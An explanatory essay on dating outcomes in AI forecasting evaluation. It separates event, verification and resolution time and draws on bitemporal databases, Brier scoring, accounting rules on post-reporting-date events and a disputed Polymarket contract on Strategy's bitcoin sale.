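# Separating when something happened from when it became verifiable in AI evaluation

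## The dates attached to an outcome

An outcome that evaluators use to grade an AI system usually has more than one date. An event happens, evidence of it becomes public hours or months later, and a platform or benchmark then records an official answer. These dates are often so close together that the difference does not matter. But if a deadline falls between them, the choice of date determines whether the answer is yes or no, and therefore whether a forecast looks good or bad.

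Suppose the board of Halvern, an invented robotics company, dismisses its chief executive, Lind, on 28 May 2026. Halvern discloses the dismissal and its date in a notice on 3 June. A forecasting platform has been running the question "Will Lind cease to be chief executive of Halvern between 1 May and 31 May 2026?" An administrator reads the notice, checks it against the question's wording and enters the answer, yes, on 9 June.

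In this example, the **event time** is 28 May, when the event in question happened. The **verification time** is 3 June, when public evidence sufficient to settle the question first existed. The **resolution time** is 9 June, when the platform recorded its official answer. The **window** is the period in which an event must happen to count, here the month of May, and the **deadline** is the end of that period, 31 May. The **confirmation delay** is the six days between the dismissal and its disclosure.

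The definition of verification time requires sufficient evidence. A rumour on 30 May that Lind had cleared out the office would not be sufficient. Nor would a notice on 3 June that Lind had left, if it gave no date, because Lind could have left on 1 June. Verification time would then be the day someone later published the date of the dismissal.

Event time determines whether the dismissal counts. It happened on 28 May, inside the window, so the answer is yes. Verification time determines which forecasts people made before the answer was public. Someone forecasting on 2 June had no public source for the answer, even though the dismissal was already five days old. By 5 June, a forecaster could have read the notice while the platform still listed the question as open. Halvern's directors knew on 28 May, so a forecast made before verification time could still have come from an insider who knew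 the answer. Resolution time determines only when the platform can issue a score.

Confusing one date with another causes a different error depending on the dates. A platform that judged the outcome by verification time would answer no, although Lind was gone by the deadline. One that accepted forecasts until resolution time would let in six days of entries from people who could look up the result. Accountants face the same gap when news about a financial year arrives after it ends, and they ask whether the news is evidence of a condition that already existed on the reporting date.

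Resolution time can lag for reasons unrelated to the event. Polymarket is a prediction market where users trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens by a deadline. To settle a contract, someone proposes an answer to UMA, a blockchain-based settlement system. Any participant may dispute the answer during a challenge period, and holders of UMA's token vote on disputes. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *Whether Is Not When* that the delay depends on this procedure, so they dated 208 geopolitical events by the first web report that met each market's rule. That date is the verification time in the terms used here. When they used these dates to decide which deadlines each event had met, their answers matched Polymarket's for 98% of the markets.

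That figure comes from a sample too narrow to show that event time and verification time are interchangeable in practice. Fan and colleagues kept only events that a single report could settle, such as a military strike, and dropped any event whose date conflicted with the market or remained uncertain by more than six hours. A boardroom decision can stay private for much longer than a strike, which reporters notice quickly.

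Research on forecasting with language models has tended to use fewer dates. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question date, a resolution date and a date for the end of the model's knowledge in its table of standard terms. It defines the resolution date as the date on which "the outcome of the event is determined", and gives a SpaceX launch as an example. One date is enough for a rocket launch that thousands of people watch live, but for Halvern the same definition could point to 28 May, 3 June or 9 June. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, gives the language model that settles its questions a stricter instruction. Only events that occurred inside the window count, and a question is unresolvable if there is no reliable timestamp for the first occurrence.

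### Two time axes in a database

Database designers have a vocabulary for this problem. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the **valid time** of a fact as the time when the fact is true in the reality that the database models. **Transaction time** is the time during which the fact is current in the database and users can retrieve it. People usually supply valid times, which may lie in the future, as with a contract that starts next month. The system generates transaction times, which cannot lie in the future, and nobody can alter past ones. A table with one time axis of each kind is *bitemporal*.

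The following table shows how a bitemporal database might record the Halvern case. Suppose the 3 June notice also names Osei as interim chief executive from 28 May and Marsh as the permanent successor from 1 September. A clerk updates the database on 3 June.

| Row | Chief executive | True from | True until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lind | 1 Mar 2021 | open | 1 Mar 2021 | 3 Jun 2026 |
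| 2 | Lind | 1 Mar 2021 | 28 May 2026 | 3 Jun 2026 | open |
| 3 | Osei (interim) | 28 May 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 | 3 Jun 2026 | open |
| 4 | Marsh | 1 Sep 2026 | open | 3 Jun 2026 | open |

Each period includes its start date and excludes its end date, so adjoining periods do not overlap. Until 3 June the database held only row 1, with no end date for Lind's tenure. The update closed that row's recorded period, rather than overwriting the row, and added the other three rows.

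Now put two queries to the table, both about 31 May:

- Who was chief executive on 31 May, according to the database as it stood on 31 May? Only row 1 was on record then, and the answer is Lind.
- Who was chief executive on 31 May, according to the database as it stood on 9 June? Rows 2, 3 and 4 were on record, and of these only row 3 covers 31 May. The answer is Osei.

Both answers are valid. An evaluator needs the 9 June version to decide the question's outcome, and the 31 May version to reconstruct what a forecaster could have looked up on the day of the deadline. An ordinary table that keeps only the latest state would return only Osei, and anyone who forecast on 30 May that Lind would stay would seem to have missed a fact that was already public.

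Valid time corresponds closely to event time; Jensen and colleagues list "event time" as an accepted short form for the instant at which an event occurs in the real world. Transaction time corresponds more loosely to verification time, because it belongs to a particular database and verification time does not. In the platform's records, the transaction time of the answer "yes" begins on 9 June, which is the resolution time. One can think of verification time as the transaction time in an imaginary archive that adds every public document the moment it appears. Since no such archive exists, somebody has to establish verification time by searching, whereas the platform's log already records resolution time.

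Developers of AI agents have begun to apply the same scheme to what an agent remembers about its user. Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, describe a user who reports taking no medication in January and mentions a new prescription in March. A store that overwrites the January entry can no longer show what was true then. Some evidence suggests that merging the two dates reduces accuracy. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, cites a memory system that gained 12.2 percentage points on two tests of long-term memory by separating the time of a conversation from the time of the events discussed. But storing both dates does not guarantee better answers. In a small trial by Niksarli and Baheti, a plain search of current entries found the right memory for five of eight questions about time, while retrieval that filtered memories by date found it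 for only three. They blame their filtering method, which pulled in too many outdated versions, rather than the two-date model itself.

### Questions, benchmarks and rewards

Evaluators attach dated outcomes to several kinds of test. One is the *forecasting question*, in which a system gives the probability that something will happen within a set period, and evaluators later score that probability against the outcome. Lee and colleagues distinguish static benchmarks, which use past questions with known answers, from dynamic ones, which keep adding questions that nobody can answer yet. Dates matter most in dynamic benchmarks, because the outcome does not exist when the system answers.

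A *capability benchmark* consists of tasks, such as programming problems, that mostly have a correct answer from the start, but the tasks' release dates can still matter. LiveCodeBench, for example, labels each of 1,055 programming problems with its contest release date, so that evaluators can compare a model's results on problems from before and after the end of its training data. Dates also matter when people ask when a system first achieved something, because event time and verification time can differ. If a system outputs a proof on 30 December and mathematicians finish checking it in February, whether the achievement counts for the old year or the new one depends on which date the benchmark's rules use.

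*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a model so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. In forecasting, the reward can be the forecast's score. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) offers environments for both benchmarking and training, so the same recorded outcome can be used to grade a model and to train one. If that outcome is wrong, the publisher can recompute the benchmark score, but training on it will already have changed the model.

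### Backtests

The most trustworthy way to test a forecaster is to collect its answers to open questions and score them as the outcomes become known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can take months or years. Researchers therefore usually use a **backtest**, in which a system forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. A backtest gives immediate feedback, so researchers can compare new models as soon as they appear.

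A backtest has an **as-of date**, and the system may not use information from after it. If the as-of date for the Halvern question is 20 May, the system's information should show Lind as chief executive and include nothing about the dismissal. The **training cutoff** is the stated end date of a model's training data. Paleka and colleagues warn that published cutoffs are only a guideline. **Temporal leakage** occurs when information from after the as-of date reaches the system under test through its training data, a search engine or some other route.

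Even an accurate cutoff protects a backtest only if evaluators compare it with the right date. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, class a question as open to leakage if it resolves before the model's training cutoff and as clean if it resolves afterwards. For a model with a cutoff of 5 June, the Halvern question counts as clean because the platform resolved it on 9 June, but the training data may well include the notice of 3 June. A safety margin reduces this risk. In one analysis, Zhang and Stadie used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff, a margin that would exclude the Halvern question. It would not help with a question whose platform took two months to enter an answer that was already public.

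### The Brier score and honest probabilities

The **Brier score** is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. With the outcome coded yes, a forecast that gave Lind's departure a probability of 0.20 scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. If the platform had gone by the date of the disclosure and coded the outcome no, the same forecast of the same event would have scored (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04.

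Real questions can be this sensitive to the event date. The United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. One week earlier, according to Fan and colleagues, the Polymarket contract for a strike by that day traded at 0.20 and the contract for a strike by 31 December at 0.75. Treated as a forecast, the 0.20 price scores 0.64, but it would have scored 0.04 if the strike had come a day later. The December price scores about 0.06 either way. A probability with a deadline combines a judgement about whether something will happen with a judgement about when, and a one-day error in the event date can change whether the judgement about timing is counted as right or wrong.

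Evaluators favour the Brier score because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest probabilities do best on average. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the term *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. The term (*q* − *p*)² is a penalty that is zero only when the forecaster honestly reports *q* = *p*. Because honesty is the only best report, the rule is *strictly* proper. With *p* = 0.30, an honest forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, one who reports 0.50 can expect 0.25, and one who reports zero can expect 0.30.

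Plausible alternatives fail this test. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, not squared, the honest report of 0.30 would have an expected score of 0.42, while a report of zero would have a better one, 0.30, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the probability of the outcome *as the platform will code it*, which matters whenever proof arrives late. Suppose a forecaster gives Lind a 30% chance of leaving in May and thinks that two out of three such departures would become public by the end of the month. If the platform goes by event time, the best report is 0.30. If it requires proof by the deadline, the probability of a recorded yes is only 0.20, and a forecaster who still reports 0.30 receives an average penalty of 0.01. The penalty is small on one question, but it recurs on every question with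 a similar delay, and it affects the forecasters who took the wording literally. When the wording doesn't specify which date counts, forecasters have to predict how the platform will resolve the question as well as whether the event will happen, and their scores measure a mixture of the two.

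## What accountants do with news that arrives after the reporting date

A company's annual accounts describe its finances on one day, the **reporting date**, but the company finishes them weeks or months later. News that arrives in the meantime may show that a figure for that day was wrong, or it may concern something that happened afterwards. International Accounting Standard 10 (IAS 10), which first took effect in 1980, gives accountants a rule for telling these cases apart. IAS Plus' *IAS 10 — Events After the Reporting Period* lists new versions in 1999 and 2003, and the 2003 version, with small amendments, is still in force.

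### The test in IAS 10

The current standard, the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 10 Events after the Reporting Period*, covers events between the reporting date and the **authorisation date**, when the company's board or management approves the accounts for issue. If later news gives "evidence of conditions that existed at the end of the reporting period", it is an **adjusting event**, and the company must change its figures. If the news reflects conditions that arose after the reporting date, it is a **non-adjusting event**, and the company leaves its figures unchanged.

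*How to distinguish adjusting from non-adjusting events after the reporting period* (2022), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), uses an image from the UK's accounting regulator for this test. Either the later event shines a brighter light on conditions at the reporting date, or the conditions changed afterwards.

IAS 10 illustrates the authorisation date with an example. Managers finish draft accounts for the year to 31 December on 28 February. The board authorises them on 18 March, and the company announces its profit on 19 March. Shareholders receive the accounts on 1 April and approve them on 15 May, and the company files them with a regulator on 17 May. The authorisation date is 18 March, and the later steps do not change it. The company must publish that date and say who gave the authorisation, so that readers know the accounts do not reflect events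 after it.

The standard's examples of adjusting events include:

- **A court settlement.** It can confirm that the company already owed money at the reporting date.
- **A customer's bankruptcy.** It "usually" confirms that the customer was already in financial trouble, so the company was unlikely to collect the debt in full.
- **Discovered fraud.** The accounts were already incorrect, and the company has only now found out.

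A fall in the value of investments after the reporting date is a non-adjusting event, because the price on that date was normally correct. A fire that destroys a factory in February is also non-adjusting, because the factory was still standing on the reporting date of 31 December.

Evidence about conditions at the reporting date can still be too weak to justify changing the accounts. The IFRS Foundation's *Module 32—Events after the End of the Reporting Period* (2018) is training material for a simplified standard whose rules on this point match IAS 10. In one example, a jury finds a company liable on a patent claim a month after the reporting date. The company plans to appeal, and its lawyers think it will probably win. The verdict alone would be evidence of an existing debt, but in these circumstances it is not compelling enough for the company to change its figures.

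### One unpaid debt under two sets of facts

The same module shows how identical news can lead to opposite treatments. A customer owes a company 200,000 currency units on 31 December, and the company's managers have no doubt that the customer will pay. In February, before the board authorises the accounts on the 28th, the company hears that the customer is going into liquidation and that the debt is worthless.

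In one version, the customer had large debts, almost no cash coming in and badly kept books. Those problems suggest it was already failing in December, so the company writes off the full 200,000 in the December accounts, even though the managers were confident at the time. The year's profit falls by the same amount.

In the other version, the customer was financially strong on 31 December, and an earthquake then destroyed its business. The debt is just as worthless, but the cause arose after the reporting date. The December accounts still show an asset of 200,000, and the loss is recorded in the following year.

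*Financial statement presentation* (2025), a handbook on US rules from the accounting firm KPMG, applies the same reasoning to physical damage. A hurricane hits a shipping terminal a week before the reporting date, and the owner estimates the loss on the assumption that two of the five slips still work. A month later, an engineer reports that none of them does. The owner increases the loss for the year that has ended, because the damage happened before the reporting date. If the hurricane had struck after that date, the figures for that year would not have changed.

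Some cases are harder because a later event has an earlier cause. In separate guidance on IAS 10, KPMG (2022) tells companies to work out the underlying causes of such an event and when they arose. This can take considerable judgement when the event is a court ruling. In an example from the KPMG handbook, two companies agree to merge in April, and a court decides the following February that the merger breaks competition law. KPMG treats the ruling as evidence about the earlier year, so the company that promised a termination fee records it in that year. Yet Ervine (2026), in *The SCOTUS Tariff Decision as a Subsequent Event*, reports that KPMG found it acceptable not to adjust for the US Supreme Court's tariff ruling of 20 February 2026, although companies had already imported goods under those tariffs. Part of the difference may be that US companies generally cannot record a possible gain,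 such as a refund, until they have realised it.

### Disclosure and the going-concern exception

If a non-adjusting event is *material*, meaning that leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions, the company must describe it in a note. The note must also include an estimate of the event's financial effect or a statement that the company cannot make one.

Suppose an uninsured paper mill, valued at 2,000,000 in the accounts on 31 December, burns down on 20 February. In the IFRS Foundation module, the balance sheet still lists the mill at 2,000,000. A note reports the fire, the loss of the mill's entire value and an expected replacement cost of 3,000,000. A reader can see what the company owned on the reporting date and what has happened to it since.

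Conditions that arise after the reporting date do not change the figures, with one exception. A company normally prepares its accounts on the assumption that it is a *going concern*, which will continue to operate. It cannot do this if its managers decide after the reporting date to liquidate it or stop trading, or have no realistic alternative, even if it was healthy on the reporting date. IAS 10 justifies this on the grounds that the effect is too pervasive to handle by adjusting individual amounts, so the whole basis of the accounts has to change.

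The accounting firm Grant Thornton applied both rules to the conflict that began on 28 February 2026, the day of the US strike on Iran. It judged the conflict "clearly not an adjusting event" for accounts to 31 December 2025. But it warned companies that had not yet issued those accounts that the conflict might affect their going-concern assessment.

### Evidence that arrives after authorisation

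Once the board has authorised the accounts, the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, or IAS 8, applies instead. It distinguishes mistakes from information that nobody could have used. A company makes a *prior period error* when it fails to use, or misuses, reliable information that was available at authorisation and that it could reasonably have been expected to obtain. If the error is material, the company must restate the earlier figures in its next accounts as if the error had never occurred, and disclose the nature of the error and the amount of the correction.

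If the information was not available when the board authorised the accounts, there was no error. The company changes its estimate from then on and leaves the earlier accounts unchanged. The IFRS Foundation module illustrates this with a hidden defect in products that a company sold before 31 December. The company had set aside 100,000 for warranty claims, and the board authorised the accounts on 1 March. The defect raises the true cost to 150,000.

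| When the company finds the defect | Warranty provision at 31 December | Where the extra 50,000 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | 150,000 | Expense of the year that ended on 31 December |
| On 31 March | 100,000 | Expense of the following year |

The defect existed on 31 December in both rows. Only the date of its discovery differs, and that determines which year's accounts include the extra cost. The drawback of closing the books is that the company knowingly leaves a figure in its old accounts that later evidence has superseded.

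IAS 8 also limits the information a company may use when it restates old accounts. If it corrects an old calculation of what it owes employees for sick leave, it must disregard an unusually severe influenza season that it learned about only after authorising the original accounts. According to the IFRS Foundation's basis for conclusions, some respondents to the draft standard objected that restating old accounts was itself "an unjustifiable use of hindsight". The final standard kept restatement but barred companies from using hindsight to calculate the corrected figures.

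### The United States rules

US companies follow Topic 855 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 855), which calls the two categories *recognized* and *nonrecognized* subsequent events. *US GAAP versus IFRS Accounting Standards* (2026), by the accounting firm EY, describes the US and IFRS rules as largely similar. Most of the differences it lists concern dates.

| | International standards | US rules |
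|---|---|---|
| When the books close | When the board or management authorises the accounts | When the company issues the accounts, if it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); for most others, when the accounts are complete and have every approval |
| Whether the company must state that date | Yes | Yes, unless it files with the SEC |
| Reissued accounts | A new authorisation date, which can bring in new adjusting events | No adjustment for events since the original issue, with limited exceptions |
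| How far ahead the going-concern assessment looks | At least 12 months from the reporting date | One year from the date when the accounts are issued or available to be issued |

If a company's accounts run to 31 December 2025 and it authorises and issues them on 31 March 2026, the international minimum runs to 31 December 2026 and the US period to 31 March 2027.

A closing date is useful only if everyone can identify it. Boras and Wildermuth (2026), in *GASB Updates Disclosure Requirements for Subsequent Events*, report that the accounting standards board for US state and local governments has replaced an undefined "issuance date" with the date on which accounts are available to be issued. The Journal of Accountancy notes that a longer period between the reporting date and the closing date can clarify the situation at the reporting date but can also cause problems for auditors.

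### A rule for evaluation

IAS 10 and ASC 855 concern company accounts, not forecasting questions or benchmarks, so extending their test to AI evaluation is an argument by analogy. The deadline of a question takes the place of the reporting date, and the last day on which the evaluator accepts evidence takes the place of the authorisation date. The resulting rule has three parts:

1. Late proof that the event happened inside the window changes the answer.
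2. An event that happened after the deadline does not change the answer, however soon it followed.
3. A date stated in advance closes the books, and the evaluator decides on the evidence available by then.

Suppose the rules for the question about whether Lind would stop being chief executive of Halvern in May allow evidence that arrives by 30 June. The time between the question's deadline and 30 June is a *confirmation period*.

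| News about Lind | Treatment in accounting terms | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on 3 June of a dismissal on 28 May | Adjusting event | Yes |
| Notice on 3 June of a dismissal on 2 June | Non-adjusting event | No |
| Notice on 3 June of a departure, with no date by 30 June | Evidence too weak to adjust | No, if that is the stated default |
| Notice on 8 July of a dismissal on 28 May | Evidence after authorisation | No, subject to the evaluator's policy on corrections |

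The first two notices arrive on the same day with similar news, like the two liquidations in February. The answer depends on what they show about May.

The accounting practice of disclosure is also worth borrowing. In the second row, a forecaster who gave Lind's departure a probability of 0.80 scores 0.64, which is poor. A note that Lind left two days after the deadline would not change the score, but readers would learn from it that the forecaster was right about the departure and wrong about the timing.

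A company revises its own estimate when new evidence arrives. An evaluator uses late evidence to establish the outcome but never to revise a forecast made on 20 May, because the purpose is to measure what the forecaster could predict on that day.

Retroactive decisions need their own rule. Suppose a court declares on 20 June that Lind's dismissal was void from the start. One could treat the ruling as evidence that Lind never stopped being chief executive, as KPMG treated the ruling on the merger, or as a new event, as KPMG treats new laws. For example, a US tax act signed on 2 January 2013 applied from 1 January 2012, but companies recorded its effects in 2013 because the law did not exist at the end of 2012. Accounting has precedents for both readings, so a question about an event that could be contested should say whether a later annulment counts.

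### Where the comparison stops working

Accountants often use a later event to infer an earlier condition, but evaluators can do this only if the question asks about that condition. Suppose a question asks whether a company will file for bankruptcy by 31 December, and it files on 10 February. For an accountant whose client is owed money by the company, the filing is probably an adjusting event, because the company must have been in trouble in December. For the evaluator, the answer is no, because the company did not file by 31 December. If the question had asked whether the company was insolvent on 31 December, the February filing would have been relevant evidence. An evaluator who applied the accounting test without this restriction would count many events that happened soon after the deadline as having met it.

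A company that doesn't know what a lawsuit will cost can also enter its best estimate in its accounts, and IAS 8 treats reasonable estimates as an essential part of preparing them. Most forecasting questions, however, must be resolved as yes or no, so an evaluator who is 70% sure that Lind left in May can't record that uncertainty.

Yes-or-no answers also make materiality harder to apply. Accountants can leave small errors uncorrected, as long as they are not doing so to achieve a particular presentation. Reversing the answer to a yes-or-no question changes the Brier score of a forecast *q* by |1 − 2*q*|. For a forecast of 0.20, the change is 0.60, which is large for one question but shifts an average over 1,000 questions by only 0.0006. A materiality threshold could be reasonable for a benchmark that reports only averages, but not for a market that pays out on each question.

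Another advantage of annual accounts over separate questions is that a cost missed in one year can be counted in the next. When the company discovered the warranty defect too late, the extra 50,000 went into the following year, and the total for the two years was right. Suppose a platform asks the Halvern question again each month and learns on 8 July that Lind left on 28 May. The May question has already closed as no, and the June answer is also no because Lind left before June began. Unless the platform reopens the May question, the departure never counts. Evaluators therefore have more reason than accountants to correct old results, even when nobody made a mistake.

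Accountants generally demand stronger evidence for gains than for losses, a habit that would do harm if evaluators copied it. In another patent case in the IFRS Foundation module, a company settles a competitor's claim for 600,000 in February. The company records the cost in the year that has just ended, while the competitor, which had thought the payment probable but not virtually certain, records the income in the following year. This caution protects investors from overstated profits. In a forecasting question, it would make one answer harder to prove than the other, and forecasters would shift their probabilities towards the easier one.

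Finally, the people who prepare and audit accounts have defined duties. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2801*, a standard from the regulator of US company auditors, an auditor should search for relevant events after the reporting date. This includes reading the minutes of board meetings, questioning executives and the company's lawyers, and obtaining a letter in which executives state whether they know of anything that requires adjustment or disclosure. Many evaluations have no auditor, and some have no named person who is responsible for the answers. In *CruxBench*, a language model settles the questions. An evaluator also usually cannot see Halvern's board minutes, so finding no proof by 30 June is weaker evidence that nothing happened than it would be for an auditor. An evaluator can still follow the disclosure rule in IAS 10 by publishing, with each answer, who settled it and the date up to which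 they considered evidence.

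## Writing a question whose event may be confirmed after the deadline

A confirmation period can prevent arguments about late proof only if the question's author states it before anyone forecasts. Polymarket traders faced the problem of late proof in June 2026. A contract with a trading volume of $301 million had a deadline for the event but none for the evidence, which arrived the morning after the deadline.

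### The Strategy contract

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is the largest corporate holder of bitcoin. It disclosed no bitcoin sales between December 2022 and June 2026. Polymarket ran a series of contracts titled "MicroStrategy sells any bitcoin by ___?" Each would resolve Yes if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the date in the title, and No otherwise. The primary source for the answer was "information from MSTR and onchain data", with a consensus of credible reporting as a backup. MSTR is Strategy's stock ticker, and on-chain data are the public record of bitcoin transfers. Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm that held Yes shares in the May contract, gives the fullest account of the dispute.

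| Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 to 31 May | Strategy sells 32 bitcoin |
| 31 May, 4:00 p.m. | The period covered by Strategy's next disclosure ends |
| 31 May, 11:59 p.m. | The contract's deadline passes |
| 1 June, by 8:09 a.m. | Strategy discloses the sale |
| 1 June, 1:00 p.m. | Polymarket adds a note to the rules |
| 3 June | A final vote settles the contract as No |

Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a routine filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, listed 32 bitcoin sold between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million, at an average of $77,135 each. It did not give the exact day of the sale, but its figures ran only to 4:00 p.m. on 31 May, so the latest possible sale was almost eight hours before the deadline. The amount was tiny compared with the 843,706 bitcoin Strategy still held, but the contract covered the sale of "any" bitcoin.

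The contract was still open for trading when the news broke. The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026) is time-stamped 8:09 a.m. on 1 June. According to Galaxy, the price of Yes rose from 10% to about 80%, and one trader bought about 700,000 Yes shares at around 76 cents each. Each share would pay a dollar if the answer was yes, so the trader stood to gain about $168,000 or lose about $532,000.

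At 1:00 p.m. Polymarket posted "additional context" on the contract's page, pointing out that no information from Strategy, on-chain data or consensus of reporting had confirmed a sale within the contract's time frame. It added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes then fell below one cent almost immediately.

Traders twice challenged a proposed answer of No, which sent the contract to a vote by holders of UMA's token. About 98.6% of the voting power supported No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The contracts in the same series with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December resolved Yes without a dispute.

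### The arguments over the rules

The first argument for Yes is that the rules used the verb "sells" for Strategy's bitcoin and did not mention disclosure. Polymarket had evidently used different verbs for sales and disclosures before, in the rules for a combined market that ran until 31 March 2026. One condition was that MicroStrategy "sells any Bitcoin"; others were that it "announces" bankruptcy or would "announce" holding at least 750,000 bitcoin.

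Supporters of Yes also pointed out that Strategy's own information was the primary source and placed the sale before the deadline. A trader known as willo2, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued in The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) that Polymarket would have closed the market on 31 May if late confirmation could not count. In a formal statement quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, another trader distinguished the date of a sale from the date of its disclosure and blamed any ambiguity on the platform's wording.

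The case for No is that at midnight on 31 May, nobody outside Strategy could show that a sale had taken place. Some holders of UMA's token made this argument, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*. BeInCrypto's *MicroStrategy Sells Bitcoin For the First Time Since 2022* describes traders spotting transfers from the company's wallets to Coinbase Prime, a brokerage service for institutions, days before the filing. But a company can move coins to a broker without selling them, so the transfers were not sufficient evidence, and verification time was the morning of 1 June.

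Galaxy acknowledges that No can be argued in good faith, on the grounds that a market cannot resolve on information that did not exist at the cutoff. This would be persuasive if Polymarket had needed an answer at midnight, but it didn't settle the contract until 3 June, when the filing had been public for two days. In accounting terms, the filing was an adjusting event, meaning later evidence of something that was already true at the cutoff.

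The remaining dispute is whether Polymarket's note explained the rules or changed them. Polymarket's documentation allows clarifications after trading begins, but they "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) defines them more loosely, to include "updates" to a market's resolution criteria. Galaxy considers the note a retroactive rule change. Galaxy has a financial interest, so its view calls for caution, but the original wording supports it.

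The lopsided vote is weak evidence that No was the better answer. According to Galaxy, UMA voters treat Polymarket's clarifications as binding and have never overturned one, so once Polymarket posted its note, they were in effect voting on whether to follow it. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that traders William Wood and Thomas Bush sued Polymarket in New York on 3 July, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices and seeking the dollar per share that a Yes would have paid.

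The outcome creates two problems for anyone who uses Polymarket's answers to grade forecasters. First, a forecast of 0.10, the price before the news, has a Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is no and 0.81 if it is yes. Second, the May contract resolved No and the June contract resolved Yes, so a researcher who had only those answers would conclude that Strategy first sold in June.

### Three possible rules

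An author who expects proof to arrive late can choose between three rules:

- **Event rule:** the event happened by the deadline, whenever the proof arrives.
- **Report rule:** the event happened by the deadline, and a public source had reported it by then.
- **Confirmation-period rule:** the event happened by the deadline, and proof became public before the end of a stated confirmation period.

The table applies them to four imaginary sales, with a deadline of 31 May and a confirmation period that ends on 30 June.

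| Date of sale | Proof becomes public | Event rule | Report rule | Confirmation-period rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | 12 May | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 28 May | 1 June | Yes | No | Yes |
| 28 May | 8 July | Yes | No | No |
| 2 June | 3 June | No | No | No |

The event rule is the most truthful, because the answer depends only on what happened. Its weakness is that a No is never completely final, since a document published in 2028 could reveal a sale in May 2026. Researchers can accept this if they are willing to correct a dataset, but a market has to pay out. Galaxy notes that Polymarket cannot reverse a resolution once UMA has finalised it, although it has issued refunds. In practice, an event rule with no end date, like the one in the original Strategy contract, stops when somebody settles the question, on a date that forecasters could not have known.

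The report rule is the fastest. A platform can check the public record at midnight and settle every question the next day, and no later discovery can change the answer. If the reports are accurate, the rule's only errors are false Nos, which occur whenever an event happens before the deadline but is confirmed after it. The rule also lets whoever controls the disclosure change the answer. A company could do this by publishing a notice on Monday morning instead of Sunday night, and an employee who had bet on No would have a reason to suggest the delay. There is no sign that Strategy timed its filing for this purpose, but under Polymarket's note the timing of the filing decided the answer.

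With a 30-day confirmation period, the same employee would have to keep the event quiet for a month, which is harder, especially if the law requires disclosure. If someone plants a false story an hour before the deadline, journalists and the company also have time to refute it before the question resolves.

The disadvantage is that a platform must wait until the confirmation period ends to record a No, whereas it can record a Yes as soon as proof appears. Meanwhile, traders' money stays locked up and benchmark scores are delayed. The wait also gives people with a stake in the answer time to fabricate evidence or pressure whoever decides. Question writers can limit this risk by specifying acceptable sources in advance and closing the question to new forecasts at the deadline. If Polymarket had stopped trading at midnight on 31 May, nobody could have bought Yes shares because of the filing.

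For most events that an interested party can disclose late, the confirmation-period rule is the best compromise. The report rule is better when the announcement is what people want to forecast. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of how UMA voters have settled past markets, describes a market on whether the National Bureau of Economic Research would announce a US recession in 2025. A recession that began in 2025 but was announced in 2026 would not count. The question is legitimate because its author asked about the announcement, but it would be a poor test of whether forecasters can predict recessions.

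### The probability of a recorded yes

The choice of rule changes the probability that an honest forecaster should report. For an event that has to be proved in time, that probability is

P(Yes) = P(event in window) × P(proved in time, given the event).

The formula assumes that the platform never records a Yes for something that did not happen. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening in the window. If it happens, proof has a 50% chance of being public by the deadline and a 95% chance of being public by 30 days after the deadline.

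| Rule | Proved in time, given the event | P(Yes) | Average Brier penalty for reporting 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report rule | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Confirmation-period rule, 30 days | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.0002 |
| Event rule, with no time limit | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last row also assumes that every such event eventually comes to light. Across 1,000 questions of this kind, about 300 of the events happen. The report rule records 150 of them as No, while the confirmation-period rule, which waits 30 days, records only 15 as No. The wait makes predicting the recorded answer almost the same as predicting the event. A forecaster who considers only the event, and reports 0.30 each time, receives a penalty 100 times as large under the report rule as under the confirmation-period rule.

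The chance that an event is proved by the deadline also depends on the length of the window. Suppose proof always takes six days, as in the Halvern case, and the event is equally likely on any day. In a 31-day window, an event on any of the first 25 days is proved in time, or about 81% of the possible dates. In a seven-day window, only an event on the first day is proved in time, or about 14%. The report rule excludes a much larger share of events from weekly questions than from monthly ones with the same confirmation delay. Real delays vary, and estimating them takes data on similar events.

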